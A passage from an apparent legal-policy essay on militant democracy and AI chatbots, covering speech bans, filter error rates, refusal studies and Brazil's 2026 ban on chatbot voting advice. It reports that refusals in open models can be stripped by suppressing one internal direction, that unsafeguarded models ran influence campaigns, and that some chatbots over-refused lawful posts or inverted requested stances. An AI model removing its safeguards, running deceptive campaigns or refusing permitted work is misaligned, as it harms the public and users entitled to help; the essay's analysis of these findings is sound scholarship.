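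Militant democrats reply that the state enforced these laws weakly and unevenly, and often let political violence go unpunished. Two hundred prosecutions in fifteen years is about thirteen a year, in a country of more than sixty million people. A Munich court sentenced Hitler to five years for treason, but he was free within nine months. Emil Gumbel, a statistician who studied the political murders of the republic's first years, counted 354 by the right, 326 of them unpunished, and 22 by the left, four of them unpunished.

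The timing doesn't settle the dispute. In May 1928, while Hitler was still banned from speaking publicly in Prussia, the Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote. Their rise began after most of the bans had ended, but it also coincided with the start of the Depression. Nobody can say how they would have done in 1930 with the bans still in place, or in 1928 without them.

Two studies get around part of this problem by comparing places within Germany. The political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) compared the Nazi vote in areas where Hitler spoke publicly between 1927 and 1933 with the vote in similar areas he did not visit. They found that his speeches had a negligible effect in every election except the presidential run-off of 1932, which followed a very short and one-sided campaign. If that is right, the speaking ban stopped speeches that would have won few votes, though they may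 have mattered in other ways, such as raising money and keeping members loyal.

The economist Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that while the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with good radio reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, radio helped the Nazis in the March election. This supports Netanel's interest in funding public broadcasters, but it is also a reason for caution about the content mandate, because whoever held office controlled the transmitters. For AI, it suggests that control of a widely used system may be more dangerous than any one speaker's access to it.

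### What prosecutions and bans did to later parties

There are few studies of modern cases, and most deal with hate-speech trials. In January 2009 an Amsterdam appeal court unexpectedly ordered the prosecution of Geert Wilders, the leader of the Dutch Party for Freedom. The political scientists Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese (2015) compared a representative sample of voters before and after the order. Support for the party immediately rose by one to five percentage points among people who moderately favoured the assimilation of minorities. In June 2010, before the trial, the party won 24 seats, up from nine. The researchers measured only the immediate reaction to one decision, and they were more cautious about how much of the later gain that reaction explains.

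Belgium's Vlaams Blok, a Flemish separatist party opposed to immigration, seems to fit the same pattern. In April 2004 a court in Ghent found that organisations linked to the party had broken the law against racism. Two months later the party won 24 per cent of the vote in the Flemish election. When Belgium's highest court upheld the judgment that November, the party refounded itself as Vlaams Belang within days. But its vote had been growing since the 1980s, so the judgment may have added little to its support.

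The record of outright bans is mixed:

- Germany's Social Democrats fell from 7.6 per cent of the vote in 1878, when Bismarck outlawed their organisations, to 6.1 per cent in 1881. They had 19.7 per cent by 1890. Their candidates could still stand for parliament throughout.
- After the ban on the KPD in 1956, West German communists founded a new party in 1968, and it has never won a seat in the Bundestag. The KPD was already very weak, so the ban had little left to suppress.
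- Turkey banned the Welfare Party in 1998 and its successor in 2001. The next year a new party led by a former Welfare mayor, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won 34 per cent, well above Welfare's best result.
- Greek police arrested the leaders of the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn in 2013, after a supporter murdered the rapper Pavlos Fyssas. The party still won 7 per cent in 2015, but it lost all its seats in 2019 and a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation the following year. In 2023 a party that one of the jailed leaders endorsed won 4.7 per cent.

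In all these cases, governments chose when to act and against whom, so later election results don't show what effect a ban had. Bans seem to work better against organisations than against opinions. Golden Dawn's street squads had largely disappeared by the time its leaders went to prison, while its voters moved to another party.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large platforms to delete clearly illegal posts quickly. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2022) found that far-right users' tweets about refugees became somewhat less hateful afterwards, and that hate crimes against refugees fell slightly in towns with many far-right Facebook users, relative to other towns. The law was a modest success, but it enforced existing speech crimes, so the findings don't show that forbidding lawful anti-democratic opinions would have the same effect.

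### What this means for proportionality

A restriction must be suited to its aim, and most courts find this requirement easy to meet. The state has to show only that the measure would help, not that it would solve the problem. Weak evidence of danger usually causes more trouble at later steps of the court's review, though much also depends on what the measure is meant to achieve.

The survey experiments suggest that a ban on chatbots arguing against democracy in private answers would prevent some persuasion, because such arguments could move a willing listener. But the field experiment suggests that few users would have such a conversation unless they asked for it, and those who wanted it could turn to an open model. The state would be restricting many curious users for a small and uncertain benefit. The ban might pass the first step but would probably fail the later ones.

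A rule against companies secretly steering their chatbots' political answers is easier to defend because it takes nothing away from users. Velez and colleagues found that hidden steering has little effect, but even a small danger can justify such a rule.

The evidence is most useful for limits on automation. Hackenburg and colleagues capped the length and speed of an AI's messages, whatever opinion it was defending, and this removed its entire advantage over coached debaters. A similar cap on unsolicited political conversations would plausibly help keep the contest between persuaders fair. Applying it to every chatbot would also make answers less informative, since the cap in the study cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

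Labels are less useful for weakening persuasion, because researchers have not found that people resist a message more when they know AI wrote it, but they can still tell voters who is speaking. A court would also have to consider counter-speech, which is milder than a ban. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written warnings about false election claims, as articles and as chatbot conversations, on 5,432 American voters around the 2024 election. In an earlier experiment, in August 2024, the same group found that such warnings reduced belief in election myths for at least a week. A state that has not tried counter-speech will struggle to show that it needs a ban.

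The findings on parties apply mainly to measures against people. If a prosecution raises support for the accused, it is unsuited to reducing that support, though it may still stop a crime or break up a violent group. Nobody appears to have tested whether restricting a chatbot has a similar effect on support. A chatbot's owner can become a martyr, though, and Musk has already called the French inquiry into Grok politically motivated.

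## Whether a limit built into a model can be narrow and open to review

The NPD had more than three years to contest the case for banning it, whereas a chatbot filter acts in less than a second, before anyone can object, and then does the same to the next user.

When a state prosecutes someone for a speech, people have usually heard the speech already, so they can judge whether the prosecution is fair. The prosecutor must prove the offence, and a wrong verdict harms one defendant, who can appeal. When a chatbot refuses to write a speech, nobody has a text to judge, and the user has to bring any complaint. A badly drawn rule causes the same mistake in every similar conversation.

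Built-in limits have some advantages. A refusal harms a user far less than a conviction, and an expert can test a filter with ten thousand requests before it goes live, which is impossible with a judge. The more of a limit a court can see, the better the court can control it.

### What each limit leaves for a judge

Deleting texts from the training data leaves outsiders the least to examine. In a report for The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) found that none of eight leading AI companies disclosed its model's training data in meaningful detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the data as a "proprietary mix" and mentions filtering, but does not list what the filters removed. Users would probably not notice a deletion, because the model knows less but does not refuse anything. A judge could order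 the company to hand over its filtering rules and samples of the deleted texts. But measuring the effect would require training a second model without the deletions, which is very expensive at full size.

Later training leaves more written records, such as principles and the instructions companies give to people who rate answers. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Companies usually keep the instructions to raters secret. A user can see that a model refused but not why, and may not notice a slant in its answers at all. A judge can read the principles and test the finished model, but no part of the model corresponds neatly to a written rule, so it is hard to prove which rule caused an answer.

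Instructions are the easiest limit to read because they are ordinary sentences. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the instructions for Claude Opus 5, which tell the model, in a passage about a dispute over export controls, to give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions". Users normally see such instructions only if the company publishes them. Since an operator can change them in minutes, a judge would need every dated version. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted, and the company traced the posts to a change in Grok's instructions. The same fault would have been much harder to trace to the training data.

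An output filter can leave the best record, because it makes a separate decision each time. The company can store the request, the draft answer and the filter's score, and a judge can count the mistakes. But this log would also show who asked for which political speech, so it would need strict limits on access and storage.

An AI company can choose whether users notice its filters. When certain filters on Claude Fable 5 trigger in Anthropic's apps, an older model answers instead and the app tells the user which one. These filters cover subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, not politics. Anthropic changed one of them, which restricts help with developing advanced AI, within two days of publishing the system card, after critics objected that users could not see it working. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argued that a hidden limit affecting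 0.03 per cent of queries would make far more people suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. A hidden limit on political speech would give people at least as much reason for suspicion.

### Prior restraint and the film censor

American courts are especially wary of limits that stop speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order closing a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. The majority allowed for exceptions, including incitement to violence and to the forcible overthrow of the government, so a defender of militant democracy could find some support in the case.

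In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court extended its suspicion of prior restraint to informal pressure. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It had no power to ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the titles, and the Court held the scheme unlawful. An official who privately urges an AI company to block a political subject could be applying similar pressure.

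*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets out what a lawful system of advance review would need. Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that they would have approved it, but convicted him for skipping the procedure. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to go to court himself, with no guarantee of a quick decision. The justices required three safeguards:

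- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected speech.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the ruling may only preserve the existing situation, and must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

A law requiring chatbots to refuse anti-democratic advocacy would fail all three if companies enforced it with an ordinary filter. The filter would block the answer indefinitely, no official would have to prove anything, and no court would review the refusal unless the user sued.

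The *Freedman* procedure would be hard to apply to every refusal, since it was designed for a censor with a finished film and several days to watch it. A court could instead review the filter itself. The government would have to prove that the forbidden category was unlawful and show how often the filter made mistakes, and the court's approval would expire after a fixed time. That would be less than *Freedman* requires, because nobody would have ruled on the particular speech, and American judges might well reject it.

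European law is less categorical. The German Basic Law prohibits censorship, which the Federal Constitutional Court interprets as a ban on requiring official approval of works before publication. The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid all prior restraints but gives them its most careful scrutiny. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), it ruled against Turkey after a court order meant to block one website had blocked everything on Google Sites, including an academic's pages. The European Court held that such blocking requires a strict legal framework and effective judicial review.

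A company that designs its own filter without official pressure does not impose a prior restraint in the American legal sense, even if the user's experience is the same as under one.

### Why most of what a filter blocks may be lawful

Suppose people have 1,000,000 political conversations with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them contain unlawful advocacy. A filter catches 95 per cent of the unlawful conversations and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others.

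If 1,000 of a million conversations are unlawful, a filter that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the lawful ones will block 950 unlawful conversations and 9,990 lawful ones. About 91 per cent of the conversations it blocks are therefore lawful, and it still misses 50 unlawful ones. Lawful conversations outnumber unlawful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many wrongful blocks.

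More generally, let *b* be the share of conversations that are unlawful, *c* the share of those the filter catches, and *f* the share of lawful conversations it wrongly blocks. The lawful share of everything it blocks is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*]. The table shows how this share changes with the filter or the number of unlawful conversations.

| Unlawful conversations per million | Share of unlawful caught | Share of lawful wrongly blocked | Unlawful blocked | Lawful blocked | Lawful share of all blocked |
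|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

Catching more of the unlawful conversations barely changes the result. To keep lawful conversations below half of those it blocks, the filter in the original example would have to wrongly block fewer than about one lawful conversation in a thousand. The same filter does much better where unlawful speech is common, as in the last row. That favours filtering accounts or groups that officials already have good reason to suspect, instead of every user.

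Unlawful cases are probably very rare in private conversations. For example, Germany's law against glorifying Nazi rule applies only to statements made in public or at a meeting, so someone who privately asks a chatbot for such a text has usually not committed that offence. A filter also processes only words, so it cannot apply *Brandenburg*, which depends on the speaker's purpose and on whether lawless action is imminent. Lawyers probably disagree about such cases much more often than once in a thousand.

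A second check would help. If a second filter had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 903 unlawful and 100 lawful conversations would remain blocked. In practice the errors would not be independent, since both filters would probably block a history lesson that quotes Goebbels. Human reviewers would do better, but they would have to read 10,940 private conversations for every million screened.

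The narrowest filter would block only texts that a court had already found unlawful. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of posts identical to an unlawful one. It also allowed orders against posts with essentially the same message, as long as the platform did not have to assess them independently. This approach works for copied posts but much less well for a language model, which can word the same message differently every time.

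Wrongly blocking a conversation also does less harm than wrongly convicting someone, because a blocked user can often rephrase the question. But militants can rephrase their questions too, so the easier a filter is to get around, the less the state gains from it.

### How chatbots treat political requests

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests, on subjects such as colonial history and diversity policies at universities. Of these, 24 were for arguments and 40 were for Facebook posts. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did what the user asked and added counterarguments. The table gives the share of requests each model accepted, along with the result of a smaller February 2024 test for companies whose models were in both.

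| Company and model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | All requests, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
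| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Only the two Chinese models refused to write arguments, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. The Western models refused only to write posts. Those refusals probably prevented very little, because a user who can get the argument can paste it into Facebook. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write 42 per cent of the lawful posts, which shows how far a company can restrict speech beyond what the law requires without a government order.

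The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. They sent each request once, in English, and did not continue the conversation. All eight companies were offering newer models by late 2026, so the figures are most useful for showing that companies can cut refusals quickly when they choose to.

Models can also limit speech in ways that a count of refusals would miss. In a chapter of the same report, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton generated requests automatically from news headlines, and no model refused any of them. But when asked for social media posts answering "no" to a question, GPT and DeepSeek each wrote a post answering "yes" 22 per cent of the time. When asked for posts answering "yes", GPT wrote the opposite 11 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 13 per cent. GPT resisted writing posts against free-speech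 principles, and DeepSeek resisted posts claiming that China destabilises the Middle East.

Companies also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with 100 topics each phrased from five political angles. It scores five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
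- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged left-wing questions drew more biased answers from the models than charged right-wing ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one response in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 per cent of the political ones could be biased under that estimate.

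OpenAI used one of its own models to grade the answers against its own definition of objectivity. The topics came from American party platforms and cultural disputes, so the test provides little evidence of how ChatGPT treats someone who argues against democracy itself. An outside study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors relied on users' judgements instead. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the study found that people saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. An operator could presumably create a slant with an equally small change.

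Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 per cent for treating opposing political views evenly. Anthropic has published the method and the questions, so others can repeat the test. It also sent the models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and Opus 4.7 handled all 600 correctly. A perfect score on 300 legitimate requests still cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a wrongful refusal rate of almost 1 per cent, which is the rate in the invented example where most of the blocked conversations were lawful. China's standard allows a much higher rate, letting a chatbot refuse up to 5 per cent of harmless test questions.

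The models did somewhat worse in simulated influence operations, where someone tries over several messages to get help with fake personas or fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 per cent. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such a campaign on their own. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task, but without them Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview each completed more than half. These results are better evidence for a built-in limit than anything about private answers, and the limit applies to deception, whatever opinion the campaign promotes. The company's June 2026 system card reports that its newer models rarely refuse harmless requests in tests of political bias and election integrity.

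OpenAI's political rules are about scale. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October) prohibits mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and the company accepts no political advertising. Campaigns may still use its products for work that people direct, such as drafting, planning and translation. These rules treat all parties alike and resemble the limits on automation that the Venice Commission accepts. A mass campaign to abolish elections that named no party or ballot measure might fall outside the ban on mass messaging, although other OpenAI rules against discouraging voting could apply.

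### What companies owe their users

OpenAI can change or drop its political rules at any time, and American users have no constitutional right to object. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt, in *Democratic Self-Defense*, compares this with German law, where constitutional rights can also affect relations between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal effect. The effect is usually indirect: judges must interpret contracts and other private law in light of the constitution, but it does not bind companies as it binds the state.

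The Federal Constitutional Court established the principle in its *Lüth* judgment of 1958. In 2019 it made Facebook temporarily restore the account of a neo-Nazi party, Der III. Weg, while leaving open how far constitutional rights bind social networks. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, addressed that question more fully on 29 July 2021, in two cases about xenophobic and anti-Muslim posts that Facebook had deleted under its hate speech rules.

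The Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook may ban lawful speech because the company has rights to run a business and to express itself. But Facebook must have an objective reason for deleting a post, and it may not act arbitrarily or discriminate between political opinions. It must tell users about a deletion at once, give reasons and let them reply, with a real chance of getting the post back. It must hear the user before it suspends an account. Facebook's terms did not guarantee this procedure, so the court ordered it to restore the posts.

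Haupt argues that countries should adopt militant democracy and horizontal effect together or not at all. A democracy that excludes some speech to defend itself also needs rules that protect users from the private companies that now police most speech. She doubts that the current US Supreme Court would accept the combination. The argument applies well to AI, because without such rules a state that relies on companies to filter political answers would avoid the restraints that bind its own officials.

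Haupt writes about social media, and the German rulings do not transfer easily to chatbots. The judges stressed that Facebook had more than 30 million users in Germany, who would lose their contacts if they left. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another within a minute. Facebook had also removed something the user had written, whereas a chatbot only declines to write something. Haupt adds that the EU's Digital Services Act has made it less certain that the rulings will remain important.

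The judges' procedure would still be useful. Like Facebook, a chatbot provider has a contract with its users, and constitutional rights entered the Facebook cases through that contract. Telling users that a political rule caused a refusal, and giving them a way to challenge it, would be a small burden. The judges did not require a hearing before a deletion, partly because an unlawful post can spread while the company waits. A private answer does not spread unless the user publishes it, so a chatbot provider has less reason to rush.

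### Models that users can download

All these safeguards depend on a company controlling the model. Three of the eight models in the Future of Free Speech test, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. Whoever does so can leave out the output filter and write their own instructions.

Refusals learned in training are only a little harder to remove. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that each of 13 open chat models had a single pattern of internal activity that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests and barely changed their other abilities. Deleting texts from the training data is harder to undo, but users can train the model further on the missing texts or paste them into the conversation.

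A limit on hosted chatbots can still have some effect, because most people use whichever chatbot is easiest to access, and running thousands of agents on one's own computers takes money and skill. To limit downloaded copies too, a state would have to ban publishing or keeping the models. That would also stop researchers, small firms and private users from using them, and it would come close to the general bans on whole systems that the UN Human Rights Committee considers incompatible with the Covenant.

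## Brazil's 2026 ban on voting advice from chatbots

Before Brazil's general election of October 2026, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) barred hosted chatbots from recommending a candidate, even when a user asks for one. The rule binds companies that offer AI systems, so it does not cover a voter who runs a downloaded model at home. Measures of militant democracy usually target democracy's enemies, but this rule applies to recommendations of any candidate.

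### What the resolution forbids

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) amended the court's permanent rules on electoral advertising. AI providers may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances, even when a user asks. They also may not express opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election, directly or indirectly. The same paragraph of the resolution also bars them from creating sexual images of candidates, or campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, wrote that the ban on recommendations was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

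The resolution also imposes a blackout around the vote. From 72 hours before the polls close until 24 hours after, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. The blackout is far shorter than South Korea's, which lasts 90 days.

Other provisions concern posts that somebody has paid to promote. Platforms must remove four kinds without waiting for a court order:

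- false or technically unproven claims that discredit the electronic voting system
- incitement to crimes against the democratic state
- posts that encourage the subversion of the constitutional order or a break with normal democratic institutions
- political violence against women.

The platform must give the user its reasons and a way to appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post, but must prove that it was lawful. This is the opposite of the *Freedman* rule, which puts the burden of proof on the censor. These provisions are much closer to militant democracy than the chatbot ban is, and some of them are viewpoint-based. For example, an advertiser needs proof to attack the voting machines but not to praise them.

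The resolution requires reasons and an appeal only when a platform removes a publication, so it guarantees neither to a user whose request a chatbot refuses.

### The court that writes the rules

The TSE has seven members, three of whom also sit on Brazil's Supreme Court. It organises elections, judges disputes about them and writes detailed rules for each one. Under Article 105 of Brazil's elections law, it must issue these rules by 5 March of the election year, after a public hearing.

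The court held that hearing on 4 February 2026 and a separate one in Belém for indigenous peoples. It received 326 contributions on the advertising rules and approved the resolution unanimously on 2 March. The draft would have let individuals pay to promote criticism of the public administration before the campaign, but the court dropped this provision after strong objections at the hearings. Several civil-society groups had also asked for obligations on chatbots.

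According to a TSE bulletin (2026), Justice Dias Toffoli defended the arrangement at a seminar in July, saying that delegating technical rules to the court allowed quicker responses than ordinary legislation could. He added that judges can remove fraudulent content without waiting for a complaint, and that politicians can lose their seats for abuses. The Supreme Court accepted part of this arrangement in June 2025, when it made platforms more widely liable for their users' posts but left the TSE's election rules in place.

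Making rules quickly is an advantage because a chatbot can change several times between elections. But the court that wrote this rule also decides whether a company has broken it, and its judges can open a case themselves. The German judges in the NPD case and the Romanian judges who annulled an election at least applied constitutions that others had written.

Article 105 also forbids the court to restrict rights or create penalties beyond those in the statute. Nunes Marques quoted the article's deadline in his opinion but left out that limit. A company challenging the chatbot ban could argue that it restricts users' right to receive information, something only the legislature may do. The court could answer that it was only applying existing rules on fair campaigning to a new technology. An appeal on constitutional grounds would go to the Supreme Court, where three of the judges also sit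 on the TSE.

### What ARTICLE 19 and its partners made of it

ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression, reviewed the resolution with two Brazilian research groups, IRIS and Aláfia Lab. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), the three organisations call the chatbot rule, which bans answers that users have asked for, very welcome and note that they had asked for rules of this kind. They cite a survey in which 9.7 per cent of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information. They worry that people receive wrong or slanted answers in private, where nobody else can notice the error.

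That concern is reasonable, but it is a better argument for requiring accuracy and outside testing than for banning recommendations, because a chatbot can invent a candidate's record without recommending anyone.

Boselli and colleagues also welcome the duty to give reasons and an appeal, though they regret that it covers only paid promotion. They are more critical of the rest:

- The blackout may add little, because the court had already banned deepfakes at all times in 2024. It has never settled whether that ban covers every synthetic image or voice of a person, or only those that look authentic.
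- Internet companies must write plans showing how they will comply, but the resolution does not clearly require them to publish the plans. On the three organisations' reading, a company that sells no political advertising need not write one at all. OpenAI, which refuses such advertising, would then be exempt.
- A judge may reverse the burden of proof when a complainant would find it excessively hard to show that content is synthetic and unlawful. The person accused must then explain how and at what stage they used AI, and show that the information is true.

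The reversed burden of proof is the most serious of these concerns. A candidate could claim that an authentic but embarrassing recording is a deepfake, and whoever posted it might be unable to prove otherwise. People who edit videos at home rarely keep technical records, and someone who reposts a clip may never have seen the original. Software that detects AI-generated material still makes too many mistakes to settle whether a recording is real. It helps that the judge must give reasons for reversing the burden, but the campaign may be over before a higher court reviews them.

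### Seven chatbots, before and after

For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested whether chatbots complied with the ban. In March, before the court published the resolution, researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and put every question in a fresh conversation. They asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, and who was best overall, on crime, on health and on the economy. They also asked for the best candidate for governor in each of five states. They repeated the test in May, with the new rule in force.

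| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent. Meta had replaced the model behind its chatbot in April, and the old model had blocked election questions. ITS Rio suggests that the new model may explain the change.

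There were also only eleven questions about candidates, so a single answer moves a chatbot's score by about nine points. DeepSeek's fall from 73 to 36 per cent amounts to four answers. The same chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, and the researchers asked each question once per round.

The researchers' definition matters even more. They counted any ranking as forbidden, whatever its basis, because they found the verbs in the resolution unclear and no case law interpreting them. In March some chatbots ordered their lists by opinion polls, while others listed names with no stated criterion. In May Claude refused to say who was the best presidential candidate, then summarised recent polls with the leader first. Grok went much further when asked about crime, advising the user to consider Ronaldo Caiado, whom it described as the candidate with the best proven record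 of reducing violence at state level. Most people would call Grok's answer a recommendation, but many would call Claude's a news summary.

The test did not measure how often chatbots refused legitimate questions, so it did not show what users lose when a chatbot complies. Meta AI had a perfect score in March because it told people almost nothing about the election. When the researchers asked it who the presidential candidates were, it replied that it had found no specific information. A company that feared a fine could easily go back to that policy.

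### Later tests

ITS Rio's fourth round, in July, covered the presidency and the races for governor across the country. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported that the chatbots ranked politicians in 90 per cent of cases. Because this round covered many more races, its figure is more reliable than May's, though the two are not directly comparable. ITS Rio now collects answers every day and shares the archive with researchers and public institutions on request. Federal prosecutors have the May report in one of their case files.

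Ekō, an international campaign group, ran a test closer to how voters behave. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers posed as three Brazilian voters with different politics and asked ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions. According to *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Diário da Região, the chatbots mostly recommended whichever candidate suited the voter's profile. Grok advised the conservative to vote for Senator Flávio Bolsonaro and the progressive to vote for President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

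The newspaper worried less about this than about the errors. Meta AI, for example, denied that the senator's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, had been convicted and jailed over the attempted coup. Advice that matches a voter's stated views is like what a well-informed friend might offer, and it does not push the electorate in one direction. It can entrench opinions, but the false answer about the coup does more obvious harm.

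Tests continued until the vote. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported in September on a study of 1,679 conversations in which chatbots were still suggesting candidates. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) described a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, in which chatbots avoided recommending a vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7 per cent of the answers that mentioned both.

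The researchers did not treat that order as a sign of political preference. Lula may have come first because he was the sitting president and led most of the first-round polls that chatbots had quoted in May. But alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first, so even the order of a list involves a choice. If the TSE read "prioritise" strictly, nearly all these answers would break the rule.

A week before the first round on 4 October, the court saw little reason to worry, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). The article found that chatbots got most facts about the election right but still cast doubt on the voting machines and often picked a candidate after declining to do so. Nascimento (2026) had argued in August, in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, that the ban needed public tests of whether chatbots obeyed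 it. The resolution, unlike China's standard, sets no such test.

### How the court handled a campaign video

One ruling shows how the judges weigh free speech in a particular case. On 13 June Lindbergh Farias, a congressman from Lula's Workers' Party, posted a realistic AI-generated video of a football match in which Lula's team beat a team that included Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption called the Bolsonaros a criminal gang. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the TSE to have the post removed, copies blocked automatically and other platforms alerted.

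All seven TSE judges confirmed a much narrower interim order on 14 August in *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). Farias had to take down the post but could publish it again with a clear label. Justice André Mendonça, who wrote the main opinion, held that satire and harsh criticism deserve strong protection. He objected only that some viewers might take the scene for real. He refused the automatic blocking because a broad, abstract ban on future content could catch legitimate criticism and journalism.

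Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the order but would have gone further. He considers it unlawful in itself to attribute invented words to someone for electoral purposes, even if the words flatter that person and deceive nobody. ARTICLE 19 and its partners had asked the court to settle this disagreement over deepfakes. The judges faced it again that month in a complaint from the other side, when an alliance led by the Workers' Party objected to an AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro shown at the Liberal Party's convention (Grecchi, 2026, *Eleições 2026*).

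The court was more careful with one politician's video than it had been with its general rule for chatbots. Mendonça's reason for refusing the automatic block applies equally to the chatbot ban, which covers an unlimited number of future answers that no judge has read.

### Is the rule neutral, and is it narrow?

As written, the chatbot ban is neutral between viewpoints because it forbids both praise and criticism of any candidate. In Sunstein's scheme, it restricts a subject without taking sides. Unlike China's content mandate, it does not require chatbots to repeat an official line, and they may still explain what each party stands for.

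Neutral enforcement is harder to guarantee. If ITS Rio's strict reading is correct, almost every provider was breaking the rule most of the time, so the court could choose which company to pursue. The ban on "indirect" favouring gives the court even more discretion. An accurate answer about a candidate's criminal conviction disfavours that candidate, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot had broken the rule or only reported a fact. Refusing to discuss candidates is not neutral either, because it favours the ones voters already know.

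The rule is also broader than its purpose requires. Protecting voters' free choice is a legitimate aim, but the rule treats a user who asks for help the same as one whom a chatbot lobbies unprompted. Publicly funded bodies in Germany and the Netherlands have long offered questionnaires that match voters with parties. A similar service using AI would probably be illegal in Brazil because it suggests parties to the user. The ban also applies outside the campaign and lasts until the court changes it.

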